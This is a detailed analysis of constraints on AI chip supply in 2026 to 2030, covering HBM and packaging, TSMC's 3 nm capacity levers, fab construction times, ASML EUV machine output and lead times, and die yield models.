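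Rubin needs HBM4, which TrendForce forecasts will make up 51 per cent of HBM shipments in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). If only half of the HBM in the table were HBM4, it would support about 600,000 Rubins a month.

### How a new generation moves the shortage

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used 98 to 99 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and their share fell to about 85 per cent. Meanwhile, Nvidia was replacing the H100, which has 80 gigabytes of HBM, with products that have up to 288. By the last quarter of 2025 the four companies were using 97 per cent of the world's HBM. TSMC's added packaging capacity and US export controls, which had cut off Chinese buyers of HBM, also contributed to that share. But using 3.6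 times as much memory in each accelerator would have strained HBM supply even if Nvidia had sold no more accelerators.

Logic was much less of a constraint in those years. The four designers used about 11 per cent of leading-edge wafers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and could get more by outbidding other customers. Blackwell's processor dies are made on TSMC's 5 nm process family. Rubin has the same 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory as the largest Blackwell, but its dies come from the 3 nm lines, which also make Google's and Amazon's newest accelerators. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of 3 nm output to reach 86 per cent in 2027, which would leave few other customers to outbid.

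Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia plans for 2027, could change the order again. Chiam and colleagues expected it to have about four times as much HBM as Rubin, in which case the memory supply in the table would support only about 300,000 accelerators a month. That plan has since shrunk. Rumours suggested four processor dies and 16 memory stacks per package, but TSMC was still planning for two dies, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). The number of logic wafers stayed the same, since two packages with two dies each need as much processor silicon as one package with four. But a forecast that counts packages would show twice as many accelerators.

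In October 2026 Nvidia was also reconsidering Rubin Ultra's memory, and Samsung and SK Hynix were aiming to ship eight-layer stacks to Nvidia from the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*). An accelerator with Rubin's eight stacks and 24-gigabit dies, but eight layers per stack instead of 12, would need 64 DRAM dies rather than 96. The HBM in the table would then be enough for about 1.9 million accelerators a month instead of 1.2 million. TSMC's packaging lines could handle at most 1.6 million, so packaging would be scarcer than memory even if the capacity for both stayed the same.

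## Adding logic wafers from existing lines and new factories

Almost every 3 nm wafer that TSMC sells in 2027 will come from a factory that already exists or is nearly finished. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei named three ways to get more from existing fabs: raising their productivity, converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm, and sharing capacity among the 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes. TSMC can also sell AI customers wafers that phone makers would otherwise have bought, which increases the supply of accelerators without adding wafers.

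### More wafers from existing lines

TSMC had very little idle capacity. It tells investors whether utilisation, the share of capacity in use, is rising but doesn't disclose the rate, which an outside estimate puts at about 97 per cent for mid-2026. With 3 nm capacity of about 180,000 wafers a month, the idle 3 per cent would be 5,400 wafers a month, enough for the processor dies of about 100,000 Rubins. If 97 per cent is an average over all TSMC's fabs, the 3 nm lines may be fuller, because Wei said in July that demand for many older kinds of chip was weak.

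Wafers also take longer to get through a fab as it approaches full capacity, because machines need cleaning and repair and wafers reach them unevenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time a job takes is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − utilisation). Going from 97 to 98 per cent utilisation therefore adds 1 per cent to output and 50 per cent to cycle time. The model assumes that jobs arrive at random. Fabs schedule wafers far better than that, so the real delay is smaller, but it still grows faster as lines fill.

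Productivity gains raise the limit on what existing lines can produce. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes several methods TSMC presented at its 2026 symposium. Software schedules the machines to cut idle time, searches for settings that let them work faster without harming the wafers, and picks the best time to clean each chamber. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei put the improvement from AI at 1 or 2 per cent and called it free. At 3 nm, that is 1,800 to 3,600 more wafers a month.

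TSMC can also add 3 nm wafers by converting 5 nm lines. The 3 nm process reuses 85 to 90 per cent of the tools that 5 nm needs, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC's Fab 18 campus in Tainan has four production buildings, called phases, for each node, so most of the machines are already on site. TSMC still has to buy the missing tools and requalify the line.

A 5 nm line converted to 3 nm probably makes fewer wafers than before, because 3 nm needs more EUV layers. If the EUV machines limit output, machines that could print 10,000 wafers a month at 5 nm could print only a little over 5,000 on the first version of 3 nm. The loss is smaller for later versions with fewer EUV layers, such as the one Rubin uses. Conversion also leaves less 5 nm capacity for Blackwell.

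TSMC probably shares capacity between nodes one process step at a time. Many steps in the 3 nm process do not need the newest machine, so TSMC can send wafers to a free machine in a 7 nm or 5 nm line. TSMC has made the equipment at Fab 18 more uniform for this purpose, but has not said how many more wafers this lets it make.

### Moving wafers from phones to AI

TSMC's revenue shows how much of the growth in AI chips came from displacing phone chips. The figures in the table are TSMC's published percentages multiplied by its total revenue. The third-quarter figures come from Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 call. High-performance computing is TSMC's category for AI chips, other data-centre chips and PC processors.

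| Revenue, $ billion | Q4 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 18.5 | 31.8 | +71% |
| Smartphones | 10.8 | 9.8 | −9% |
| 3 nm wafers | 9.4 | 15.4 | +63% |
| 5 nm wafers | 11.8 | 13.1 | +11% |
| 7 nm wafers | 4.7 | 4.7 | −1% |

The node percentages are shares of wafer revenue, not total revenue, so the dollar figures in the last three rows are somewhat too high. The growth rates are more reliable, although they include price rises.

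TSMC's quarterly revenue from high-performance computing rose by about $13 billion, while its phone revenue fell by only $1 billion. Even if AI chips took over all the capacity that phone makers gave up, that would explain less than a tenth of the growth. Wei said in April that expensive memory was weakening demand for PCs and phones, but that the high-end phones TSMC mostly supplies were doing better. He also said TSMC does not "play favorites" among customers. A larger shift may come as high-end phones move to 2 nm and free up 3 nm capacity.

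Chiam and colleagues considered a case in which phone makers give up a quarter of their 3 nm wafers. In that case, AI customers would get about 9,100 more wafers a month. The next table compares this with the other ways to add wafers, using assumed sizes where TSMC gives none.

| Lever | Assumption | Extra 3 nm wafers a month for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity | Utilisation rises from 97 to 98% | 1,800 |
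| Productivity | 1–2% improvement | 1,800–3,600 |
| Conversion | TSMC converts 10,000 wafers a month of 5 nm capacity | 5,000–10,000 |
| Phones | Phone makers give up a quarter of their wafers | 9,100 |

The total is about 18,000 to 25,000 wafers, or 10 to 14 per cent of 3 nm capacity. Excluding the phone wafers, which are not new output, it is 5 to 9 per cent. TSMC is already using all of these measures, so the baseline should include much of even this smaller gain.

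Output in 2026 grew much faster than these methods would suggest. Estimates by Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis for late 2025 imply about 130,000 3 nm wafers a month, so reaching 180,000 a year later means growth of nearly 40 per cent, before any of the new 3 nm fabs had opened. Conversion alone is unlikely to explain this, because even if TSMC gained one 3 nm wafer for each 5 nm wafer it gave up, it would have lost 50,000 5 nm wafers a month, yet 5 nm revenue rose. TSMC probably also installed new tools in clean rooms that still had space. It must have decided to buy most of them in 2025 or earlier, so extra money in 2026 was not the main cause of the growth.

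### From an empty site to volume output

To build a new fab, a company first needs a site with stable ground, room for later phases and enough workers nearby. It then needs permits for construction, air emissions and waste water. The fab also needs a very large and steady supply of electricity and water. Wei said in January that he worried about Taiwan's electricity supply because TSMC could not expand without enough power.

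Builders then put up the shell (the foundations, frame, walls and roof). They build the clean room inside it, where filters keep dust off the wafers, and install pipes for gases, chemicals and purified water. Technicians install the production tools and connect them to these supplies. During qualification, engineers check each tool and then run trial wafers through the whole line until the chips match those from an established fab. Volume output begins when the fab starts making chips for sale, and the ramp to full output follows.

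Companies usually publish the dates of groundbreaking, first tools and volume production, but not the dates of the stages in between. The ranges below are therefore rough estimates, chosen to fit the published dates of the fabs that follow.

| Stage | Rough duration | What it overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| Site | None on an existing campus, otherwise up to a year | Permits and design |
| Permits | A few months to over a year | Site and design |
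| Power and water | One year to several | Permits, shell and clean room |
| Shell | 8–15 months | Power and water |
| Clean room | 4–8 months | Last months of the shell |
| Tool installation | 6–12 months for the first group | End of the clean room, qualification and ramp |
| Qualification | 3–6 months | Later tool installation |
| Ramp to full output | 12–24 months | Installation of the remaining tools |

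Permits can come much faster for a fab on an existing campus. TSMC was still applying for permits for its fourth Arizona fab in January 2026, and a few months later Tom's Hardware listed that fab as under construction.

Two earlier TSMC fabs show how long the stages take together. TSMC broke ground on the first phase of Fab 18 in January 2018 and planned to move in tools about a year later. It announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, began construction in spring 2021 and held a ceremony for the first tools in December 2022.

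| Interval | Fab 18, phase 1 (Tainan) | First Arizona fab |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to start of construction | – | 11 months |
| Start of construction to first tools | 13 months | 20 months |
| First tools to volume output | 15 months | 23 months |
| Start of construction to volume output | 28 months | 43 months |

The Arizona fab took 15 months longer than the Tainan fab, even though Arizona was copying an established node and Tainan was introducing a new one, which is normally slower. TSMC blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers skilled at installing the equipment. US subsidies make the Arizona fabs cheaper for TSMC, but they could not provide experienced installers at short notice.

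### Construction times by country

The broadest historical comparison is John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020.

| Location | Average days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
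| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21.5 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| United States | 736 | 24 |
| South-East Asia | 781 | 26 |
| All fabs | 682 | 22 |

Fab construction in the US has slowed. Fabs built there in the 2010s took 918 days, or 30 months, which is longer than the overall American average. The sample also covers fabs of all kinds, many much smaller and simpler than a 3 nm fab. The averages run from the start of construction to first production, so they leave out site selection, most of the permitting and the production ramp.

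Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, reported a wider gap in 2025, with construction taking about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. It attributed the difference to slower permitting in the United States and round-the-clock construction in Taiwan. The figures come from Exyte's own experience, without a published sample, and a company that sells construction services has some interest in describing the obstacles. But 38 months is close to the 43 that TSMC needed for its first Arizona fab, so it is a better guide to a modern American fab than VerWey's 24.

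### Three new 3 nm fabs

Wei said on the April 2026 call that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. This is only a rule of thumb, and in January he had given the same two ranges for how long a customer takes to design a chip for a new process and then ramp it up. By this rule, a fab that TSMC commits to in December 2026 would start volume output between December 2028 and December 2029 and reach full output between December 2029 and December 2031.

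#### The second Arizona fab

TSMC announced this fab in December 2022 and planned to start production in 2026, then postponed it to 2028. In April 2025 it told investors that the building was complete. In January 2026 it planned to install the tools that year and moved the start of production up to the second half of 2027 because customers wanted more chips. By October it was installing the tools and planned to start production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript.

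The fab will have taken more than four and a half years from announcement to output. That is within the three to five years that Wei allows for building and ramping together, but the ramp will only just have begun. Construction accounts for only part of that time, because at least 27 months will have passed between the end of building work and the first volume output. TSMC appears to have waited to equip the fab until demand justified the cost. Because the building was already finished, TSMC could then aim for output about a year and a half after announcing the faster schedule. The new schedule is between three months and a year and a half earlier than the old one, depending on when in 2028 production would have started.

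#### The Tainan fab due in early 2027

On a call in April 2026, TSMC announced a new 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2027. That is 8 to 14 months after the announcement, less time than Fab 18's first phase took just to go from first tools to production, so the work must have started earlier. Focus Taiwan's report on the call describes TSMC as already building the new lines.

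If the fab follows Fab 18's 15-month interval, its first tools arrived between about October 2025 and March 2026. In that case, the shell existed before most investors had heard of the fab. TSMC may have originally built the shell for another purpose, since it does not normally add capacity to a node that has reached its target.

#### The further Tainan fab due in early 2028

In October 2026 TSMC added another 3 nm fab in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. This leaves 14 to 20 months, well short of the two to three years in Wei's rule. The prepared remarks do not mention whether TSMC already had a site or a shell, but the earlier construction times allow a rough check. Counting back from January and from June 2028 gives the latest dates on which construction could have begun:

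| Benchmark | Time from construction to output | Start of construction |
|---|---|---|
| Exyte, Taiwan | 19 months | June–November 2026 |
| VerWey, Taiwan average | 21.5 months | March–September 2026 |
| Fab 18, phase 1 | 28 months | September 2025–February 2026 |
| Wei's rule | 24–36 months | January 2025–June 2026 |

By Exyte's figure, TSMC could break ground after the October announcement, but only if output starts near the end of the half-year. The other three figures put the start of construction before the announcement. TSMC therefore almost certainly had the land and utility connections by then, and had probably started construction. An existing campus would also let it share power, water and experienced staff with neighboring fabs.

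The apparent conflict with Wei's rule largely disappears when both timelines are measured between the same points. He presumably counts his two to three years from the commitment to build, which may come long before the public announcement. He counts the further one to two years from the start of volume production, so a fab that begins volume production in the first half of 2028 would reach full output between early 2029 and mid-2030. A forecast that adds its full capacity in 2028 would count many wafers too early.

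TSMC's Kumamoto fab in Japan is an intermediate case because it already had a site and some building work done. Tom's Hardware listed its construction as stalled in 2026, while TSMC was changing the plan from a 7 nm-class process to 3 nm. TSMC now expects volume production in 2028, 20 to 32 months after it announced the change. That range still overlaps with Wei's two to three years.

### Which stages money can shorten

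Money has let TSMC build more fabs at once. Its capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to a planned $60–64 billion in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, it built or converted nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four before. There is much less evidence that it finished each phase faster. If a buyer pays for ten fabs instead of five, it may get twice as many wafers, but the first ones would arrive at about the same time.

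The shell is the easiest stage to speed up. A contractor can run three shifts a day instead of one and build large sections off site while other workers lay the foundations. Exyte's comparison suggests that these methods, together with quicker permits, can halve the time. But only so many people can work in one building, and all the big projects draw on the same pool of specialists. Money also can't easily buy permission for night work where local rules forbid it.

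A company can save more time by building the shell before it needs it. Suppose the shell costs $4 billion and capital costs 10 per cent a year, so keeping it empty costs $400 million a year. If demand rises, the company can open a 25,000-wafer-a-month fab one year earlier. At $20,000 a wafer, that adds $6 billion in sales and, at a 60 per cent gross margin, $3.6 billion in gross profit. On these invented figures, an empty shell is worth keeping if the chance of needing it in a given year is more than about one in nine. TSMC is building shells for its third and fourth Arizona fabs while it equips the second.

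TSMC plans to close two old fabs, which process 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, and use the space to support leading-edge products. It has also discussed using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on condition that TSMC operates the factory.

Extra money does less to speed up clean-room work and tool installation. More crews help, but they have to make many connections in order, and a careless installation can contaminate the room. Installation also has to wait for the tools to arrive, and toolmakers have order backlogs.

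Qualification is even harder to speed up. A trial wafer must go through the whole process before engineers can test the finished chips, which takes about four months at the normal cycle time, so two consecutive full trials take eight. A new fab has short queues and can run its trials faster, and engineers can test parts of the process separately, but they can't correct a fault until they find it on a wafer. Better methods help more than extra spending. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC used AI to compare and adjust machine settings, which cut the time to validate new tools and reach volume production by more than 20 per cent. The ramp also depends partly on finding and correcting faults, because early wafers contain more faulty dies.

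How soon money spent in December 2026 produces wafers therefore depends mostly on what is already standing. The following dates use the two TSMC fabs and Exyte's figures, and assume that the tools are available as soon as the building is ready:

| Starting point in December 2026 | Months to volume output | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Finished shell in Taiwan | 15 | March 2028 |
| Finished shell in the United States | 23 | November 2028 |
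| Prepared site in Taiwan | 19–28 | July 2028–April 2029 |
| Prepared site in the United States | 38–43 | February–July 2030 |
| No site or permits, United States | 49–54 | January–June 2031 |

Tom's Hardware cites reports that TSMC reached about 60,000 3 nm wafers a month with two or three fab phases in 2023, which implies 20,000 to 30,000 per phase. If the four 3 nm fabs due in 2027 and 2028 are each the size of one phase, they would eventually add 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, or 44 to 67 per cent of late-2026 capacity. TSMC has already committed to all four, so they are part of the baseline. A fifth fab of the same size on a prepared Taiwanese site would add another 11 to 17 per cent, but if it opened in late 2028 it might not be full until 2030.

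## Waiting for lithography machines and other tools

The start dates above are based on tools being available as soon as the building is ready. That is now optimistic for EUV machines, because a chipmaker that orders one in December 2026 will probably not receive it before 2028.

A clean room with most of its tools installed may still produce nothing. Each wafer goes through the same few kinds of machine dozens of times, so if one kind is missing, every wafer stops at the first step that needs it. Suppose a fab needs ten EUV machines to make 25,000 wafers a month. If only four have arrived, it can make 10,000, even if all its other tools are in place. If none have arrived, it can't finish any 3 nm wafers. As Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, a late delivery can therefore hold up the return on a much larger investment.

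### How ASML builds an EUV machine

SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel describes the four main parts of an EUV lithography machine in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026. The first part is the light source, which comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer in San Diego. It releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one three times with a laser, and the last pulse makes the tin give off EUV light. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the second part, the optics, uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors from many very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon.

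The other two parts are moving stages, one for the mask and one for the wafer. They accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the force of gravity while the machine prints one 26 × 33 mm rectangle after another. Each layer must line up with the one below to within about 3 nm.

ASML assembles the machine near Eindhoven in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes, and rebuilds and tests it in the customer's fab. Patel says this takes many months. It also requires trained installers, so ASML needs more field staff as well as factory staff to raise output.

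According to Patel, no other company can fill a gap in ASML's production, and ASML depends on more than ten thousand suppliers. Patel says each machine has about 18 mirrors, so Zeiss has to make about 1,200 a year for 65 machines. That is too few for mass production, and the work is too exact to teach quickly. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Zeiss and the other suppliers were not the limiting factor, according to *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters article carried by KSL. That suggests ASML's own assembly work is the limit for now. But suppliers that can keep up with 110 machines a year might not keep up with 200.

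### The queue for machines

ASML (2026) gave the size of its planned expansion in its July 2026 results. Low-NA (numerical aperture) machines are the standard type of EUV machine, and newer high-NA machines have wider optics that print finer patterns. Immersion machines are the most advanced deep-ultraviolet machines. ASML published the 2026 figures and the percentages, and the later numbers follow from them.

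| Machines a year | 2026 | 2027 (planned) | 2028 (under study in July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA EUV | about 65 | about 85 | about 110 |
| Immersion deep ultraviolet | about 130 | about 170 | about 220 |

ASML plans to make this increase without building new clean rooms, according to *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026). It missed an earlier target of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, which SemiAnalysis reported in *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*. Weak orders may explain that shortfall better than production problems, but ASML may still not reach 110 machines in 2028.

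By October even this plan was too small. Fouquet said that supply in 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", as quoted in Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers wanted to order for 2029 and even 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). KSL reports that ASML was not yet accepting those orders, because it did not want to fill its schedule and then have to turn away later customers. It was also asking for down payments large enough to hurt anyone who cancelled.

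ASML's response to the extra demand is a rare direct measure of how much money can increase the supply of these machines. According to KSL, ASML is considering making perhaps a dozen more in 2028, on top of the 110. That would raise output by about 11 per cent, roughly two years after customers asked for more. A larger increase would require more factory space. ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, but does not expect the first phase to open before 2029.

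Some of the extra money will go toward higher prices rather than more machines. ASML plans to charge more in 2027 and 2028, and Hsiao reports that TSMC, ASML's largest customer, is resisting.

### From order to working machine

ASML does not quote a standard delivery time, but its order book gives a rough one. In July 2026 it had orders for nearly all of its 2027 EUV output and a significant number for 2028, according to Statementdog's earnings call transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). A chipmaker that orders in December 2026 and gets a 2028 delivery slot would wait 13 to 24 months for its machine. If rebuilding and testing then take six months, the machine would start work between July 2028 and June 2029. If 2028 is already full, the wait would be a year longer.

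Qualifying the production line then takes another three to six months, so the first volume output would come between October 2028 and December 2029. The table below compares these dates with the construction dates given earlier and shows whichever is later.

| Starting point in December 2026 | Volume output if tools are ready | Volume output with EUV machines from the 2028 schedule |
|---|---|---|
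| Finished shell in Taiwan | March 2028 | October 2028–December 2029 |
| Finished shell in the United States | November 2028 | November 2028–December 2029 |
| Prepared site in Taiwan | July 2028–April 2029 | October 2028–December 2029 |
| Prepared site in the United States | February–July 2030 | February–July 2030 |

The wait for machines removes most of the advantage of having a finished building. It does not delay an American fab starting on a bare site, which could not use the machines any sooner.

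TSMC may be able to avoid the delay. It told investors in July that it did not "foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans, because it works with toolmakers well in advance. On 15 October, the day after ASML's warning, it left its 2026 capital spending plan unchanged, though by then it must have committed most of that money. TSMC's statement and ASML's warning can both be true, because TSMC was describing its own plans, for which it has presumably reserved machines, while ASML was adding up demand from all its customers. In that case, the shortage falls mostly on newcomers such as Terafab and on any fab that TSMC has not yet planned, which is the kind of fab that new money would pay for. TSMC could move machines to such a fab from another project, but that would delay the other project.

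### Etch, deposition and inspection tools

Several companies make etch and deposition tools, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, so a buyer has more choice than in lithography. KLA is the largest maker of inspection tools, and ASML makes some too.

Few current lead times for these tools are public, but the effect of a wait depends on how far construction has progressed when the chipmaker orders them. Fab 18 and the first Arizona fab each took more than a year to get from the start of construction to the first tools, so a one-year wait for an etching tool ordered on the day construction started would not have delayed either. If the shell is already finished, the same wait delays the first wafer by up to a year.

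Immersion machines could be as serious a constraint as EUV. Patel counts about 70 lithography layers on a 3 nm wafer, of which 20 use EUV. Deep ultraviolet machines of various kinds, including immersion machines, print the other 50. ASML's immersion output was about the same in 2026 as in 2025, and the company plans to increase it at the same rate as EUV output.

### How many EUV machines a fab needs

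The number of machines depends on how many EUV exposures each wafer needs, how many wafers a machine can expose in an hour, and how much of the time it is running. Patel uses 20 exposures, 75 wafers an hour and 90 per cent uptime. An exposure here means one layer printed across the whole wafer. With 730 hours in a month, one machine can make:

75 × 0.90 × 730 ≈ 49,300 exposures a month

A fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month at 3 nm needs 2 million exposures a month, which takes about 41 lithography machines. Twenty more machines, roughly the increase ASML plans between 2026 and 2027, would allow another 49,000 wafers a month. This assumes that every machine works on 3 nm wafers, that none stands idle for lack of wafers, and that the fab has enough of every other tool.

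The result depends heavily on the speed of the machines. Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* uses 230 wafers an hour, about three times Patel's figure.

| Wafers an hour | EUV exposures per wafer | Machines for 100,000 wafers a month | Extra wafers a month from 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 51 | 39,000 |
| 75 | 20 | 41 | 49,000 |
| 120 | 20 | 26 | 79,000 |
| 230 | 20 | 14 | 151,000 |

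Speeds like 230 come from tests under standard conditions. In production, many layers take longer because they need more light than the test uses, and machines also spend time on setup and test wafers. If the roughly 280 EUV machines in the world averaged 230, they could make 42 million exposures a month. TSMC's 3 nm lines need only about 3.6 million, so chipmakers would have little reason to queue for more machines. Patel's 75 is therefore more believable as an average for the existing machines, many of which are old. New ones are faster, so 20 of them would probably allow somewhat more than 49,000 wafers.

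A 3 nm fab the size of one TSMC phase, which processes 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, needs 8 to 12 lithography machines if each handles 75 wafers an hour. The dozen extra machines ASML is considering for 2028 would equip one such fab if memory makers took none of them. Logic and memory customers each accounted for about half of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026.

### Will EUV machines cap AI output?

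Patel argues that by 2028 or 2029 ASML will be the main constraint on AI computing. The argument starts from an estimate that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity using Rubin systems needs 55,000 3 nm wafers, 6,000 5 nm wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. The 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million EUV exposures, and all the wafers together need about 2 million. If a 5 nm wafer needs about 13 exposures, that leaves nearly five for each DRAM wafer, so memory uses about 40 per cent of the total.

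One machine makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so a gigawatt a year takes about three and a half machines. Patel expected about 700 machines by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips and memory. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants 52 gigawatts a year by then, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about the same. Elon Musk wants another 100 in space. The total is about 256 gigawatts a year, which is above the 200-gigawatt maximum, but it would be 156 without Musk's 100.

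Buyers could easily afford to pay ASML far more for its lithography machines, but ASML would still need time to build them. The three and a half machines needed for a gigawatt of data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its price, the cost of the gigawatt would rise by less than 3 per cent, even before spreading the cost of the machines over the many years they last.

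Patel's March forecast of ASML's output was too low. Patel expected 80 machines in 2027 and, even with a very aggressive expansion, only a little over 100 a year by 2030. Four months later ASML was planning about 85 for 2027 and studying 110 for 2028. This raises the ceiling only a little, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will be ones that ASML built earlier. If ASML makes 110 a year from 2028 to 2030 and chipmakers retire none, there will be about 760 machines instead of 700, enough for 217 gigawatts.

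Faster machines could matter more. Patel leaves speed improvements out of the calculation for simplicity, but expects light sources to go from 500 to 1,000 watts. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs, and its quarterly revenue from service and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion to €3.3 billion between the first and third quarters of 2026. If upgrades sped up the roughly 345 machines in use at the end of 2026 by 10 per cent, they would add as much lithography capacity as 34 new machines, more than half of ASML's output that year. Upgrades also avoid most of the wait for a new machine, but they add finished wafers only if the rest of the fab can keep up.

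Chipmakers can also use fewer EUV exposures. Cutting the roughly 25 EUV layers of TSMC's first 3 nm process to 20 lets the same machines print 25 per cent more wafers. High-NA machines may also take over some of the work. Intel already uses them for certain layers of its 18A process and has approved those layers for production on both high-NA and standard EUV machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Their contribution is small so far, since ASML sold only one in the second quarter of 2026.

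Chipmakers could also take machines away from other products. The energy-data firm Enverus estimates that AI used only 20 to 25 per cent of the world's EUV exposures in 2025. Much of the rest went to ordinary memory and to other processors. Patel's claim that no more capacity can be taken from phones and PCs is therefore doubtful for EUV machines as a whole, though it may be nearly true of TSMC's 3 nm lines. Some of the EUV machines used for other products belong to companies that do not make accelerators, and AI customers could use them only by moving their designs to those companies or by buying the machines.

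Enverus expects AI's share to rise only to about 30 per cent by 2030, with output of 25 gigawatts a year. With 700 machines in total, that works out to more than eight machines per gigawatt, compared with Patel's three and a half. The two estimates may assume different chips or count gigawatts differently. But if the higher figure is closer to the truth, 700 machines could support only about 83 gigawatts a year, and EUV would become the limit much sooner.

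Patel's interviewer suggested going back to 7 nm chips, which chipmakers can produce without EUV by printing each fine layer in several deep ultraviolet exposures. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, does about a third as many 16-bit calculations per second as an early Blackwell chip. Patel replied that the real gap is wider, because large models run on many chips at once. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 160 GPUs to serve one of its models. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip but at about one terabyte a second between chips, so splitting work among more and weaker chips wastes time and power. Patel thinks the industry could still go back to 7 nm chips if computing power becomes scarce enough.

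EUV is better understood as a limit on growth than as a fixed ceiling. The number of machines would rise from about 280 in early 2026 to 760 at the end of 2030, a 2.7-fold increase. If upgrades and newer models also make the average machine 30 per cent faster, and AI's share of exposures stays the same, exposures for AI can grow by about 29 per cent a year. If AI's share instead rises from 25 to 60 per cent, they can grow by about 53 per cent a year. Computing power can grow faster than exposures as accelerators improve.

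## Yield learning and the climb to full output

ASML's machines limit how many wafers a fab can process, but the fab's output of working chips also depends on its yield, the share of dies on each wafer that work. On a new production line, most dies may be defective. Yield rises over months or years as engineers find and remove the causes of defects. A fab that doubles its yield doubles its output of working dies without buying more machines.

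### Why large dies fail more often

A speck of dust or a badly etched hole can break a circuit and ruin a die. Defect density, D, is the average number of these fatal defects per square centimetre, so a die of area A has A × D of them on average. To find the chance that it has none, imagine dividing the die into n tiny squares, each with a chance of AD ÷ n of containing a defect. If defects fall independently, the chance that every square is clean is (1 − AD ÷ n)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller, this approaches the Poisson yield formula:

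yield = exp(−A × D)

Each of Rubin's processor dies measures about 8 square centimetres. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a die has four defects on average, and only 2 per cent of dies work. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the average falls to 0.8, and 45 per cent work. A wafer with 65 dies therefore produces about one good die at the higher defect rate and 29 at the lower.

Defects reduce the yield of small dies much less than that of large ones. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 61 per cent at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, so a phone maker can use a new process long before an accelerator designer can. This is probably one reason AI chips moved to 3 nm about three years after TSMC began producing chips on that process.

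Real defects tend to cluster, because a scratch or a dirty chamber leaves many of them in one place. Clustering spares some dies, since several defects often land on a die that one of them would have ruined anyway. Manufacturers therefore commonly use the negative binomial formula, which lets the defect density vary from place to place:

yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

The number α comes from the fab's own data. A low α means strong clustering, and a very high one gives the Poisson result again.

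Designers can also sell dies with a few faults. Most of an accelerator die consists of copies of the same processing block, so designers can switch off the faulty ones. Nvidia's H100 has 144 such blocks, with 132 of them active in the main version. The last column of the table shows the share of dies that Nvidia could sell, according to the Poisson formula, if these blocks made up three-quarters of the die and the chip could tolerate two defects there but none elsewhere.

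| Defects per cm² | Perfect dies, Poisson | Perfect dies, negative binomial (α = 2) | Usable dies, with up to two faulty blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 11% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 31% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 51% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 69% | 90% |

The wafer count for Rubin was based on an assumed yield of 60 per cent. Reaching that yield would require a defect density of about 0.06 per square centimetre if every die had to be perfect, but 0.2 is enough when dies have spare blocks. Spare blocks also reduce the gain from later cuts in defect density. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the number of perfect dies by about 25, but the number of usable dies by only five.

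### How engineers raise the yield

Engineers first have to find the defects. They print test structures next to the product dies. Each is a simple pattern that reveals one kind of fault. A long zigzag wire stops conducting if metal is missing anywhere along it, and current passes between two interlocking combs of wire only if stray metal joins them. Blocks of memory also help, because every bit has an address, so engineers know exactly where to look when one fails. Inspection machines scan some of the wafers between steps and compare each die with its neighbours.

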